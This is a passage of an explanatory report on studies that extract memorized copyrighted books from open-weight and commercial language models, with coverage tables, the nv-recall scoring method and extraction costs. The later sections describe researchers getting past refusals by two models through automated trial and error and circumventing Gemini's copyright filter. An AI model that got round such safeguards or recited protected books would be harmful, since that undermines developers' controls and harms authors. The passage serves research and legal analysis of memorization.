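Controls with Phi 4 were harder to interpret because the model had memorized quotations from other sources. It reproduced passages amounting to 1.7 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the researchers found each of them on at least three web pages. Such quotations limit what the method can establish about DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma, because a high probability for a passage shows that the passage was in the training data, but not whether the whole book was.

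The gap between the controls and the threshold was large enough that the team could have set the threshold lower and found more memorized text. But a language model writes grammatical prose, so it chooses among far fewer plausible continuations than random typing would, and a much lower threshold would need many more controls to rule out chance matches. The team kept the higher threshold, so the published coverage figures are minimums. They also count only exact matches, though the same researchers have since estimated probabilities for near-verbatim text.

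### Results for books and models

The table gives coverage for seven of the books and six of the models, using 50-token prefixes and the 0.1 percent threshold. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 2.6% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 12.0% | 58.2% |
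| *The Great Gatsby* | 1.5% | 12.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| *1984* | 1.9% | 16.2% | 67.3% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 30.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 0.1% | 2.0% | 19.8% | 68.7% | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.9% | 49.1% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| *Beloved* | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

These books are exceptions. Most models had memorized almost nothing of most of the 200 books, and much of what the team extracted was boilerplate such as the copyright notice. David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* and Graham Greene's *The Third Man* are typical, with coverage below 3 percent in every model. Most of the books by the authors suing Meta are similar.

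Llama 3.1 70B stood out, with coverage above 50 percent for 15 of the 200 books and above 10 percent for about 40. The 15 include all four *Harry Potter* novels in the sample, *Ulysses* and *Waiting for Godot*. Llama 3 70B, its immediate predecessor, had similar results. Outside the Llama family, only Qwen 2.5 72B passed 50 percent for any book, and it did so for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*.

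Llama 3.1 70B has memorized effectively all of the novel *1984*. The figure is only 81 percent because the Books3 file also contains an editor's foreword and an appendix, which the model has not memorized.

Extraction probabilities vary even within a heavily memorized book. In Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is 96 percent at the standard threshold, 91 percent at a minimum probability of 1 percent, and 75 percent at 10 percent. About 43 percent of the book lies in suffixes that the model would produce at least half the time. The 96 percent figure is the relevant one for a claim that the weights encode the book, while the 43 percent figure is a better guide to what a person might see after a few attempts.

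Memorization varies even among books by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of 14 percent for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, less than 1 percent for his novel *The Water Dancer* and zero for his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*. Because results differ from book to book, the paper casts doubt on whether class actions are a suitable way to litigate memorization.

Different models often memorized the same passages. The seven largest all reproduced text from the same two areas of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and the researchers found that both contain famous lines that many websites quote. Several of the models had memorized little else from the novel.

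### What longer prefixes reveal

The conclusion that most models have not memorized most books depends on the length of the prefix. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Beloved* is about 12.5 percent with a 50-token prefix from the novel and nearly 80 percent with an 800-token prefix. The model had memorized most of the novel, but the shorter prefix was not enough to extract it.

This does not happen with every book. Coverage of Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her* stayed very low even with 800-token prefixes. Coverage of *We Were Eight Years in Power* rose a great deal, but some long stretches were not extractable at any prefix length. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also yielded more of that book with longer prefixes, but most of it remained unextractable. For all the books, each increase in prefix length added less coverage than the one before.

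The team tried longer prefixes on only four books from the collection because of the computing time required. Running *We Were Eight Years in Power* through Llama 3.1 70B took about an hour and a half with the usual passages and 13 hours with the longest ones. It is therefore unknown how many of the other books that look only lightly memorized would turn out like *Beloved* with longer prefixes.

### Why some books and not others

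Repetition is the explanation best supported by earlier research, and Cooper and colleagues expected it to matter here. They included popular books because they suspected that text from them would also appear in many places outside Books3. The results broadly fit that expectation, since classics that anyone may republish, such as *Pride and Prejudice* and *Frankenstein*, have high coverage in many of the models.

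But popularity alone is a poor guide to how much of a book a model has memorized. Coverage in Llama 3.1 70B is only about 2 percent for *Gone Girl* and 1 percent for *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, both huge bestsellers. A book can sell millions of copies without much of its text appearing on the web. Testing whether repetition explains the difference would require counting how often each book's text occurs in Meta's training data, which outsiders don't have.

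Model size also affects memorization. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized far more of nearly every heavily memorized book than the 8B model of the same generation. But the 8B model reached 57 percent for *Pride and Prejudice*, so even a fairly small model can retain much of a single work. The pattern does not hold for books that hardly any model has memorized. If one counts only suffixes with a probability of at least 50 percent, Pythia 12B has memorized slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B, though both figures are under 0.3 percent.

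Neither size nor the presence of a book in the training data can explain the differences between generations of Llama. Meta trained all of them on Books3, and within each size class the newer models have generally memorized more. James Joyce's *Ulysses* is an extreme case:

| Model | Coverage of *Ulysses* |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 10.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1% |

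The researchers attribute such differences to developers' training choices. They name deduplication as one known to affect memorization. Similarly sized models from different companies also differ widely on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, even though the evidence strongly suggests that they all trained on the whole book.

The study doesn't show which training choices made the difference. Meta changed many things between Llama 1 and Llama 3.1. It also added books from LibGen, another pirate library, which may have given the newer models more copies of some titles. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to train several large models that differ in one respect at a time.

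### Regenerating a whole book

High coverage doesn't prove that a model can write out a book from start to finish. In the window measurement, the researchers supply the correct text before every suffix. A model writing on its own continues from its own output, and after one wrong word it may never return to the original text.

Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to regenerate *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with Llama 3.1 70B. They prompted it with the first few words of the first chapter. Their program repeatedly added the model's output to the prompt and dropped the oldest text once the prompt reached a set length. From then on, any text from the book in the prompt had been produced by the model itself.

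The program used beam search, a standard method that follows several possible continuations at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. This can recover the correct text even where the right token is only the second choice, because the correct continuation soon becomes more probable overall than the wrong one. Beam search doesn't pick tokens at random, so the same run gives the same text every time.

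The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. After minor clean-up, the team compared the two texts word by word and got a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics. Very occasionally, the model skipped a one-line paragraph.

The model had a little help. At the end of a chapter it tended to signal that the text was finished, so the program inserted the heading "Chapter" with the next number to make it continue. Someone who had never read the book could have supplied these headings. The researchers also tried a handful of configurations before they found one that worked.

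They describe the run as an existence proof. It shows that a language model can contain a whole novel in recoverable form, but it used the model that had memorized the most and, of the 200 books, the one with the highest coverage in that model. The team says that most of the other books it tested would not behave this way.

The run also depended on having the weights, because beam search compares the probabilities of many possible tokens at every step. The researchers could control how the program picked tokens and what it did when the model would otherwise have stopped. They were using a base model, and no company filtered its output. They already knew from the window measurements which book to try. Customers of a production model can usually do little of this.

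## August to September 2025: how the Stanford–Yale team tested four commercial models

In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) warned lawyers against arguing that a model reproduces a client's entire book word for word. Carlini, who had led the GPT-2 research that lawyers in copyright suits often cite, thought this argument was probably wrong, though "not technically impossible". Llama 3.1 70B proved to be an exception, but nobody had yet shown the same for a model running on a company's servers.

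Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025 through the companies' APIs, which let a customer's software send text to a model and receive its answer. Companies change these services over time, so a result from one month may be impossible to repeat the next. The team therefore kept to a short period in which it could test the same books on all four models.

### The models and the thirteen books

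Each company had published a knowledge cutoff for its model, the date its training data ended. The cutoffs were June 2024 for GPT-4.1, October 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, November 2024 for Grok 3 and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None had disclosed exactly what the training data contained. Lawsuits and public statements suggested that books were very likely included, but the researchers had no way to check whether a particular title was.

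The researchers mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, because a book that one developer's model has memorized is probably common in the sources that other developers use. Eleven of the thirteen books are still in copyright in the United States: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *The Catcher in the Rye*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code*, *The Hunger Games*, *Catch-22* and *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan. *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* are in the public domain. The researchers took their reference copies from Books3, which had circulated since 2020, years before any of the models' training cutoffs.

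The list favours books that are likely to be extractable, but with short prefixes, *Beloved* had yielded far less of its text than the first *Harry Potter* novel.

### From an opening passage to a long text

The test had two phases. In the first, the researchers gave each model a short passage from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. A program compared the response with the text that comes next in the book and computed a score between 0 and 1 from the longest unbroken run of text they shared. The team moved to the second phase only if the score reached 0.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers got past the refusals with automated trial and error, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly.

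A 60 percent match with a short passage is weak evidence, especially since the opening lines of famous novels appear on many websites. The researchers used the score to decide whether a long run was worth attempting, and did not count it as extraction.

In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without giving it any more text from the book or other information about it. Each response became part of the conversation, so the model was continuing its own earlier output. The run with Llama 3.1 70B had worked similarly, but an API offers nothing like beam search, so any wrong word a commercial model wrote stayed in the text it was continuing.

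A run ended when the model refused, when the researchers reached their request limit, or when the output contained a phrase that usually marks the end of a book. Server errors also cut some runs short. In early experiments, the team ended a run when the book's last sentence appeared. It then noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote "THE END" after reproducing a whole book, and switched to stock phrases like this so that the stopping rule no longer depended on the book's text.

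The researchers then joined all the model's responses, in order, into one long text. They compared this text, which excluded the opening passage they had supplied, with the book.

The researchers warn against ranking the models by their scores, for two reasons. First, they adjusted the procedure for each model because early experiments had shown that the models responded differently, so a higher score may reflect a better-suited procedure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they tried nine combinations of settings on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and then used the most successful one for every book, although it was not the best one for every book. Second, they mostly report a single run for each model and book, the one that extracted the most. A fair comparison would need many more runs under matched conditions.

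### A novel published after the cutoffs

As a negative control, the team used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel by Gareth Brown released digitally on July 31, 2025. That was six months after the latest of the four models' cutoffs and a couple of weeks before the experiments began, so the novel is very unlikely to have been in any model's training data. All four models failed the first phase, as the researchers had expected.

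The control matters most for the two models that had refused. With enough attempts, one might match the book by luck, and then the first phase would prove very little. The researchers also made repeated attempts with the control novel, and none reached the threshold.

Still, the control consists of only one novel, whereas Cooper and colleagues had run more than 300 controls on open-weight models. The novel failed the first phase, so the team never ran the second phase on it. The control is complete in one sense, because a book that fails the first phase never receives an extraction score. But as a result, nobody tested the scoring method on tens of thousands of words that a commercial model had written to continue a book it could not have seen.

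Failing the first phase does not show that a model never trained on the book, either. *The Duchess War* failed with all four models, although it is in Books3. The models may never have trained on it, they may have memorized too little of it, or the researchers may have started from an unhelpful passage.

### How nv-recall works

A run could produce from just over 100 to about 250,000 words. The output might follow the book for pages, then skip a paragraph, repeat a chapter or turn into a new story with the same characters. The standard 50-token test is far too narrow for such output. The word-by-word comparison that Cooper and colleagues had used for Llama 3.1 70B worked because that model's output matched the book almost perfectly. With a looser text, it would also count many short coincidental matches, since any two English novels share thousands of phrases like "and then he".

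The researchers needed a measure that tolerates a changed comma but ignores coincidences. They called it near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, and it takes six steps:

1. Remove trivial differences. A program converts both texts to lower case, makes quotation marks, dashes and ellipses uniform, and deletes the underscores that mark italics in Books3. It then splits both texts into words at the spaces.
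2. Find the exact blocks. The program looks for the longest run of words that occurs in both texts. It then repeats the search in what remains before and after that run, and so on. The resulting blocks are in the same order in both texts, and no part of the book can belong to more than one block.
3. Merge close neighbours. If only a word or two separates one block from the next, the program joins them.
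4. Drop the short blocks that remain.
5. Merge and drop once more. This time the program accepts wider gaps but demands much longer blocks.
6. Add up the matching words in the surviving blocks and divide the total by the number of words in the book.

The thresholds for the two rounds of merging and dropping were the same in every run:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Widest gap between blocks that the program will merge | 2 words | 10 words |
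| Largest difference between the gap in the book and the gap in the output | 1 word | 3 words |
| Shortest block that the program keeps | 20 words | 100 words |

The first round corrects for small differences. The program splits the text at spaces, which leaves punctuation attached to words, so "cold," with a comma and "cold" without one count as different words. A single missing comma cuts an otherwise identical passage into two blocks with a one-word gap. If the program discarded every block below 100 words at this point, it would lose long passages in which the model had changed only punctuation.

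The second round handles slightly larger changes, such as a rephrased clause. By then the program has removed every block under 20 words, so it cannot use the wider limit to join stray phrases.

The rule about the difference between gaps, which the researchers call alignment, ensures that the blocks are in corresponding places in the book and the output. For example, two blocks might be 2 words apart in the book but 9 words apart in the output. Both gaps are within the second round's 10-word limit, but the program keeps the blocks separate because the gaps differ by 7 words.

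### A worked example

For example, a 1,000-word book and an output might share four exact blocks of text. Three are close together and have 60, 45 and 30 words. In both the book and the output, the first and second are 1 word apart, and the second and third are 6 words apart. The fourth block is a stray match of 12 words somewhere else.

In the first round, the program merges the blocks of 60 and 45 words into one block of 105 words, because the 1-word gap is within the limit of 2. The 6-word gap is too wide, so the 30-word block remains separate. The program then drops the 12-word match, which is below the minimum of 20.

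In the second round, a gap of 6 words is within the limit of 10, so the program merges 105 and 30 into a block of 135 words. That is above the minimum of 100, and the block survives. The score is

nv-recall = 135 / 1,000 = 13.5%

The merged passage covers 142 words of the book, but the 7 words in the gaps don't count, because the model got them wrong.

If the second gap were 15 words instead of 6 and everything else stayed the same, the program could not merge the 30-word block in either round. The second round would then discard the block because it is too short on its own. Only the 105 words would remain, and nv-recall would fall to 10.5 percent, even though the model reproduced as many of the author's words as before.

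The score would fall to zero if the first block also had 50 words instead of 60, because the merged block would have 95 words and the program would drop it too.

### Why the score is a minimum

The researchers accepted such losses on purpose. They had tried several sets of thresholds, compared the results, and read outputs alongside the books. They concluded that lower minimum lengths and a wider second gap would also have been reasonable, but chose the strictest set that still recognized a passage broken up only by punctuation.

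Out of the same caution, the team didn't count the words in the gaps. In one passage of *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, small differences had split the text into six blocks. The program merged them into one and counted 141 words, although the passage covers 150 words of the novel. A reader would probably say the model had reproduced all 150.

The program can also miss text that appears in the wrong place, because the blocks have to be in the same order in both texts. If a model wrote chapter three before chapter two, the program could match only one of them and would count the other as missing from the output, even if every word was correct. A passage that the model writes five times still counts once.

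Extra material in the reference file also lowers the score, because the whole file counts towards the book's length. Cooper and colleagues note that the Books3 copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* ends with the first chapter of the next novel in the series. A model that reproduced only the first novel, even perfectly, would score below 100 percent against that file.

These results cover only the text the model produced, and it may have memorized much more. Most runs started at the beginning of the book and had to continue from there, so if the output departed from the original in chapter two, the researchers might never find out that the model could have recited chapter ten.

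### Reading the percentages

Because nv-recall is a share of the whole book, the same amount of extracted text gives a lower score for a longer book. Four thousand words are about 8 percent of *The Great Gatsby*, which has roughly 48,000 words, but 1.4 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, which has about 292,000. The researchers therefore also report the number of matching words.

The score also doesn't measure how much other text a model produced. In the worked example, nv-recall is 13.5 percent whether the output has 200 words or 20,000. For each run, the team therefore also reports how many words in the book the program did not find in the output, and how many words in the output it did not match to the book. An output with high recall is close to a usable copy if it contains very little additional text, but if it contains a great deal, a reader would first have to separate the copy from the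 rest.

The nv-recall scores are not comparable with the coverage figures for open-weight models. The researchers supplied the correct preceding text before every short piece when they tested the open-weight models, whereas nv-recall describes one long text that the model wrote after a single excerpt.

### Could the score be too high?

Cooper argues that a total like nv-recall is no more valid than the individual matches in it. The final minimum of 100 words equals 130 to 140 tokens, well over twice the conventional 50.

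The 50-token convention and this study's 100-word blocks can't be compared by length alone, because the convention requires an unbroken run, whereas the blocks can have gaps. In principle, five exact runs of 20 words with a few different words between them would pass, although none of them would be long enough by itself. This seems very unlikely to happen by chance, since the runs would all have to match the same page of the same book, in the right order and with almost the right spacing.

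The researchers also considered whether the program might merge blocks with quite different words between them. In the first round, they tried allowing a merge only if the words in the gap resembled the original. This check made no real difference to the results, so they left it out.

Some of the unsuccessful runs also suggest that accidental matches did not inflate the scores. Given the opening of *Beloved*, Grok 3 wrote about 26,000 more words, and nv-recall was zero. Across the study, text that did not match a book often still used its names, themes and plot. One would expect accidental matches in such text, but in this run the program found none long enough to count. The run isn't a true negative control, because Grok 3 may well have trained on *Beloved*, but it does show that a long imitation of a novel need not raise the score.

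The researchers' prompts could not have supplied the matching text either. The researchers gave the model one short passage from each book, and their later requests did not refer to the story.

### What an extracted passage reveals about secret training data

A model can only memorize text it trained on, so anyone who claims to have extracted a passage from a model is also claiming that the model trained on it. For Pythia or Llama, researchers can support that second claim with documents about the training data. Ahmed and colleagues had no such documents for any of their four models, so they had to infer from the output what the models had trained on.

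The inference rests on the usual argument that a long match is too unlikely to be an accident. Carlini finds that people without technical training grasp this more easily with pictures. Given only the name Ann Graham Lotz, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a photograph of her from its training data, and nobody would have thought the match was a coincidence. Similar reasoning applies when a language model reproduces a page of a novel.

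Because ChatGPT's training data was secret, Nasr and colleagues had searched for ChatGPT's output in a large collection of public text. Ahmed and colleagues already knew which book they were looking for, and that it was available in Books3 and, in many cases, in other pirated collections such as LibGen. They base their argument on the length and accuracy of the matches and on how little of the book they had supplied.

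Other methods of finding out what a model trained on are much less conclusive. Membership inference uses statistical tests of a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular text was in its training data, for example by checking whether the model gives the text a suspiciously high probability. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that an author can't use these tests as proof. The author would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for a model that did not train on the text. That would require a comparison model identical except for the missing text, and nobody can afford to retrain a large commercial model to provide one. Zhang and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that avoid this problem. Two require the author to have planted special text or a hidden watermark in the work before the company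 collected it. The third is extraction, the only one available for a novel published decades ago.

Extraction also has a weakness, because a model can complete text word for word without having seen an exact copy of it in training. Koyejo and Liang, who also worked on the January study, had helped to investigate this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a small model with 1.6 billion weights and collected about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens that it could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, a step that Zhang's team considers impossible for commercial models. The new model could still complete about 40 percent of the sequences.

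For every such sequence the researchers looked up, they found a near-duplicate in the training data that the deletion had missed because it was not an exact match. When they deleted everything that contained five consecutive tokens from one of the sequences, the share fell to about 1 percent. Much of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had composed the text independently.

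Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could produce the effect deliberately. They took recent texts that the models had almost certainly not seen and trained the models further on scrambled versions. In one test, they replaced about half the tokens of a social media post with random ones, choosing a different half for each version. Even a model with half a billion weights pieced the original together and reproduced it exactly.

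For books, these experiments change the wording of the conclusion more than its substance. The sequences in the first experiment were short, and the model had to supply only 25 tokens, or about 19 words. In the second, the researchers built the training data for the purpose. A model that recites hundreds of words of a novel may have learned them from a different edition, a badly scanned copy or many overlapping quotations. In each case the author's text was in the training data in some form, though perhaps not as one complete and accurate copy.

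Ahmed and colleagues claim that the passages they extracted were in the training data, word for word or nearly so. They extend this claim to a whole book only for the four that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost completely. Even for those four, the output does not show whether Anthropic got the text from Books3, another collection or pages scattered across the web.

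## What the four commercial models reproduced

Three of the four models reproduced most of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Ahmed and colleagues report that nv-recall, the share of the book reproduced near-verbatim, was 95.8 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent for Grok 3 and 4.0 percent for GPT-4.1.

| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
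|---|---|---|---|---|
| nv-recall, headline figure | 95.8% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
| nv-recall, appendix | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| Matching words | 76,001 | 60,974 | 56,870 | 3,182 |
| Longest passage, in words | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |
| Requests to continue | 480 | 171 | 52 | 31 |
| Cost of those requests | $119.97 | $2.44 | $8.16 | $1.37 |

The study's appendix, which lists exact word counts for every run, gives slightly lower percentages for this novel than the headline figures. The project page repeats the headline figures without mentioning the difference. Most of the difference could come from using different lengths for the book. The appendix divides by 82,382 words, and the Books3 copy of the novel ends with the first chapter of the next one in the series. If the headline figures leave that chapter out, the divisor might be about 79,350 words. The appendix's word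 counts would then give the published 95.8, 76.8 and 4.0 percent for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1. But Grok 3 would come to 71.7 percent instead of the published 70.3, so the book's length can't explain the whole difference. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about what the models had memorized.

The longest passage, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, corresponds to more than 30 pages of the printed novel. Even GPT-4.1's longest passage has more words than the longest extract Nasr and colleagues had obtained from ChatGPT, which was roughly 650 words. However, their extract was an exact match, while the passages here may contain small differences.

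### Results for twelve books

The next table gives the number of matching words for each book and model, with nv-recall in brackets. All figures come from the appendix. *The Duchess War* and the negative control are missing because they failed the first phase on all four models.

| Book | Words in book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 48,177 | 46,972 (97.5%) | 4,519 (9.4%) | 7,118 (14.8%) | no second phase |
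| *1984* | 100,024 | 95,512 (95.5%) | 5,913 (5.9%) | 9,638 (9.6%) | 3,585 (3.6%) |
| *Frankenstein* | 69,704 | 65,714 (94.3%) | 1,684 (2.4%) | 1,052 (1.5%) | 1,377 (2.0%) |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 82,382 | 76,001 (92.3%) | 60,974 (74.0%) | 56,870 (69.0%) | 3,182 (3.9%) |
| *The Hobbit* | 95,343 | 66,891 (70.2%) | 4,921 (5.2%) | 6,910 (7.2%) | 1,867 (2.0%) |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 198,267 | 70,660 (35.6%) | 0 | 100 (0.1%) | 105 (0.1%) |
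| *The Hunger Games* | 99,964 | 32,581 (32.6%) | 998 (1.0%) | 2,344 (2.3%) | 108 (0.1%) |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 73,566 | 7,396 (10.1%) | 701 (1.0%) | 2,611 (3.5%) | 531 (0.7%) |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 292,416 | 16,501 (5.6%) | 355 (0.1%) | 3,749 (1.3%) | 226 (0.1%) |
| *Beloved* | 97,759 | 1,957 (2.0%) | 360 (0.4%) | 0 | 129 (0.1%) |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 139,537 | 1,081 (0.8%) | 0 | 0 | failed first phase |
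| *Catch-22* | 174,344 | 243 (0.1%) | 157 (0.1%) | 0 | failed first phase |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely, with headline figures of 94 percent or more for each. PPC Land's *Stanford researchers extract entire copyrighted books from AI models*, a trade press report, gives 97.5 percent for *The Great Gatsby*, 95.5 percent for *1984* and 94.3 percent for *Frankenstein*. These match the appendix, so only the fourth book, the first *Harry Potter* novel, has two different figures. That novel and *1984* are still in copyright in the United States.

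Most runs extracted far less. Of the 45 runs in the table, 34 reached 10 percent or less. Eighteen of those stayed below 1 percent, including five in which the program found no passage long enough to count. Of the 11 runs above 10 percent, eight used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two used Grok 3 and one used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The high results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 depend heavily on the first *Harry Potter* book, which accounts for about three quarters of the matching words from Gemini and more than 60 percent of those from Grok. Gemini's next-best result was 9.4 percent, for *The Great Gatsby*. For *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, also a bestseller, Gemini wrote 6,300 words and none of them counted as matching. The study shows that these two models can reproduce most of a copyrighted novel, but it shows this for only one book.

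A model's score on a book's opening did not reliably predict how much of the rest it would reproduce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the maximum first-phase score on *Catch-22*, then wrote about 74,000 words, of which only 243 matched the novel. Its first-phase score on *The Catcher in the Rye* was 0.61, just above the minimum of 0.6, but it reproduced about 7,400 words of the book. The researchers found that a typical run followed at least part of the first chapter and then departed from the original.

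### How close the copies are

Claude's text of *1984* is close to a usable copy. It has 99,071 words, about 950 fewer than the reference file, and the program could not match 3,559 of them to the book. Claude's version of the first *Harry Potter* novel has 2,421 unmatched words.

The copy of *The Great Gatsby* has the highest recall but is messier. It contains 5,220 words that the program did not match, partly because Claude repeated long passages. Ahmed and colleagues say the copy is not pristine. They published side-by-side comparisons for *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, which are in the public domain, and only short excerpts from the copyrighted books.

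Claude's version of *The Hobbit* is only a loose copy. It contains 70 percent of the novel, but the program found no match in the book for about 60 percent of the 167,153-word output, or about 100,000 words. The researchers let this run continue for 1,000 requests, longer than any other, because text from the book kept appearing.

The matching passages are very close to the originals. In one excerpt from *The Catcher in the Rye*, Grok 3 reproduced Holden Caulfield's description of an old teacher showing off a Navajo blanket. The most visible change is that the old man gets "a big kick" out of buying it instead of "a big bang".

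### Thousands of words in a few percent

Several of the low percentages are still a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 3.9 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel is 3,182 words, the length of a long magazine article. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is 3,749 words, and the longest passage was 836 words. Claude's 5.6 percent of the same novel is about 16,500 words, roughly a third as long as *The Great Gatsby*. The 35.6 percent of *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* is longer than *Frankenstein*.

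In that last case, the limit of 600 requests also capped the percentage. Claude had written only 96,703 words when the run reached the limit, less than half the novel's length, so even a flawless run of that length would have scored below 49 percent. About 73 percent of what Claude wrote matched the book. It is unknown how much more of the novel Claude would have reproduced with more requests.

The smallest scores are much weaker evidence of memorization. Grok 3's result for *Goblet of Fire* is 100 words, the minimum the program accepts. GPT-4.1's result for *The Hunger Games* is 108 words, all from its first response, because it refused to continue. Any total below 200 words must come from a single passage, because each passage must have at least 100 words. Such a passage could come from a website that quotes the beginning of a famous novel, so it is not evidence that the model has memorized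 much of the book.

### Text that resembles a book without copying it

When a model stopped reproducing a book, it usually kept writing, often about the same characters, events and themes in new words. The researchers noticed this with all four models and every book.

In one example from the Stanford–Yale study, GPT-4.1 produced a recognizable version of the opening scene of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, though only a few consecutive words are the same. In the novel, a patrol of the Night's Watch, which guards a northern border, meets inhuman creatures called the Others in a forest. Martin writes, "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood." GPT-4.1 wrote, "A shadow emerged from the trees, tall and gaunt". A little later in its version, the young knight Ser Waymar faces the Others alone with his sword and dies while another character watches.

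The researchers picked two such excerpts at random from the output and searched the novel for their phrases to make sure that neither was copied. None of this writing counts towards nv-recall. The paper's main text gives this run a score of exactly zero, but the appendix lists 226 matching words, another small inconsistency between the two.

The appendix also reports how many words in each output the program did not match to the book. For Grok 3 on *A Game of Thrones*, the number is 247,276. It cannot be used to measure imitation, because it includes repeated passages, copied text in the wrong order and matches too short to count, as well as text the model made up. Ahmed and colleagues did not try to separate these or to measure how closely the new text followed the books' plots. They mention the unmatched text because copyright law covers more than near-verbatim copying, and they leave the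 analysis to later work.

### Attempts needed after a refusal

The researchers allowed themselves up to 10,000 attempts per book to get past the initial refusals by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The table shows which attempt produced the best-scoring response, though a lower-scoring response that also passed may have come earlier.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 6 | 5 |
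| *The Hobbit* | 23 | 24 |
| *Frankenstein* | 43 | 24 |
| *Beloved* | 6 | 42 |
| *1984* | 6 | 183 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 6 | 213 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 6 | 1,405 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 258 | 5,179 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 6 | 7,842 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 23 | 9,949 |
| *Catch-22* | 23 | failed |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 2,143 | failed |

For six of the ten books on which both models passed, GPT-4.1 took at least 20 times as many attempts as the other model. Both models needed few attempts for the other four, and GPT-4.1 needed slightly fewer for the two in the public domain. Two books are too few to tell whether copyright status made a difference.

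Once Claude 3.7 Sonnet had started on a book, it did not refuse again in any of the final runs. GPT-4.1 refused in every run before it got past the first chapter, which ended the run. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, its last response before refusing was "That is the end of Chapter One." The only other refusal in the second phase came from Grok 3, which followed *1984* until the 24th request and then offered to continue the story in a way that respected the source.

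The project page labels Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 "not jailbroken", meaning the researchers did not have to get around a refusal. For Gemini, the label is accurate only for the first phase. In early trials, a filter against reciting copyrighted material cut off Gemini's output during the second phase, and the researchers found a way around the filter before the runs in the table.

### GPT-4.1, chapter by chapter

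The researchers tested GPT-4.1 again because the main experiment might have missed memorized text when the model refused to continue. They started a separate run for each chapter, gave the model the chapter's first sentence and tried to extract the rest. They were more persistent this time when it refused. They then combined the matching passages from all the chapters, counting each part of the book only once.

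This recovered more text than the main experiment had. GPT-4.1's low scores therefore reflect where it stopped answering as well as how much it had memorized. The researchers had suspected this because GPT-4.1 could answer a request at one time and refuse the same request at another.

GPT-4.1's higher chapter-by-chapter scores are not directly comparable with the other models' scores, because the researchers supplied more of the book's text, one sentence for every chapter, and put in far more effort. Their experiments with GPT-4.1 on the first *Harry Potter* novel cost up to $22.36 in total, compared with $1.37 for the main run. They did not repeat the other three models' runs chapter by chapter, so it is unknown how much those models' scores would have risen.

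An informal trial also suggests that the main experiment underestimates what OpenAI's system could produce. The researchers extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through ChatGPT's web application, which they could not reliably do through the API. Their procedure also worked in Anthropic's chat application. Neither trial is part of the reported results.

### What the runs cost

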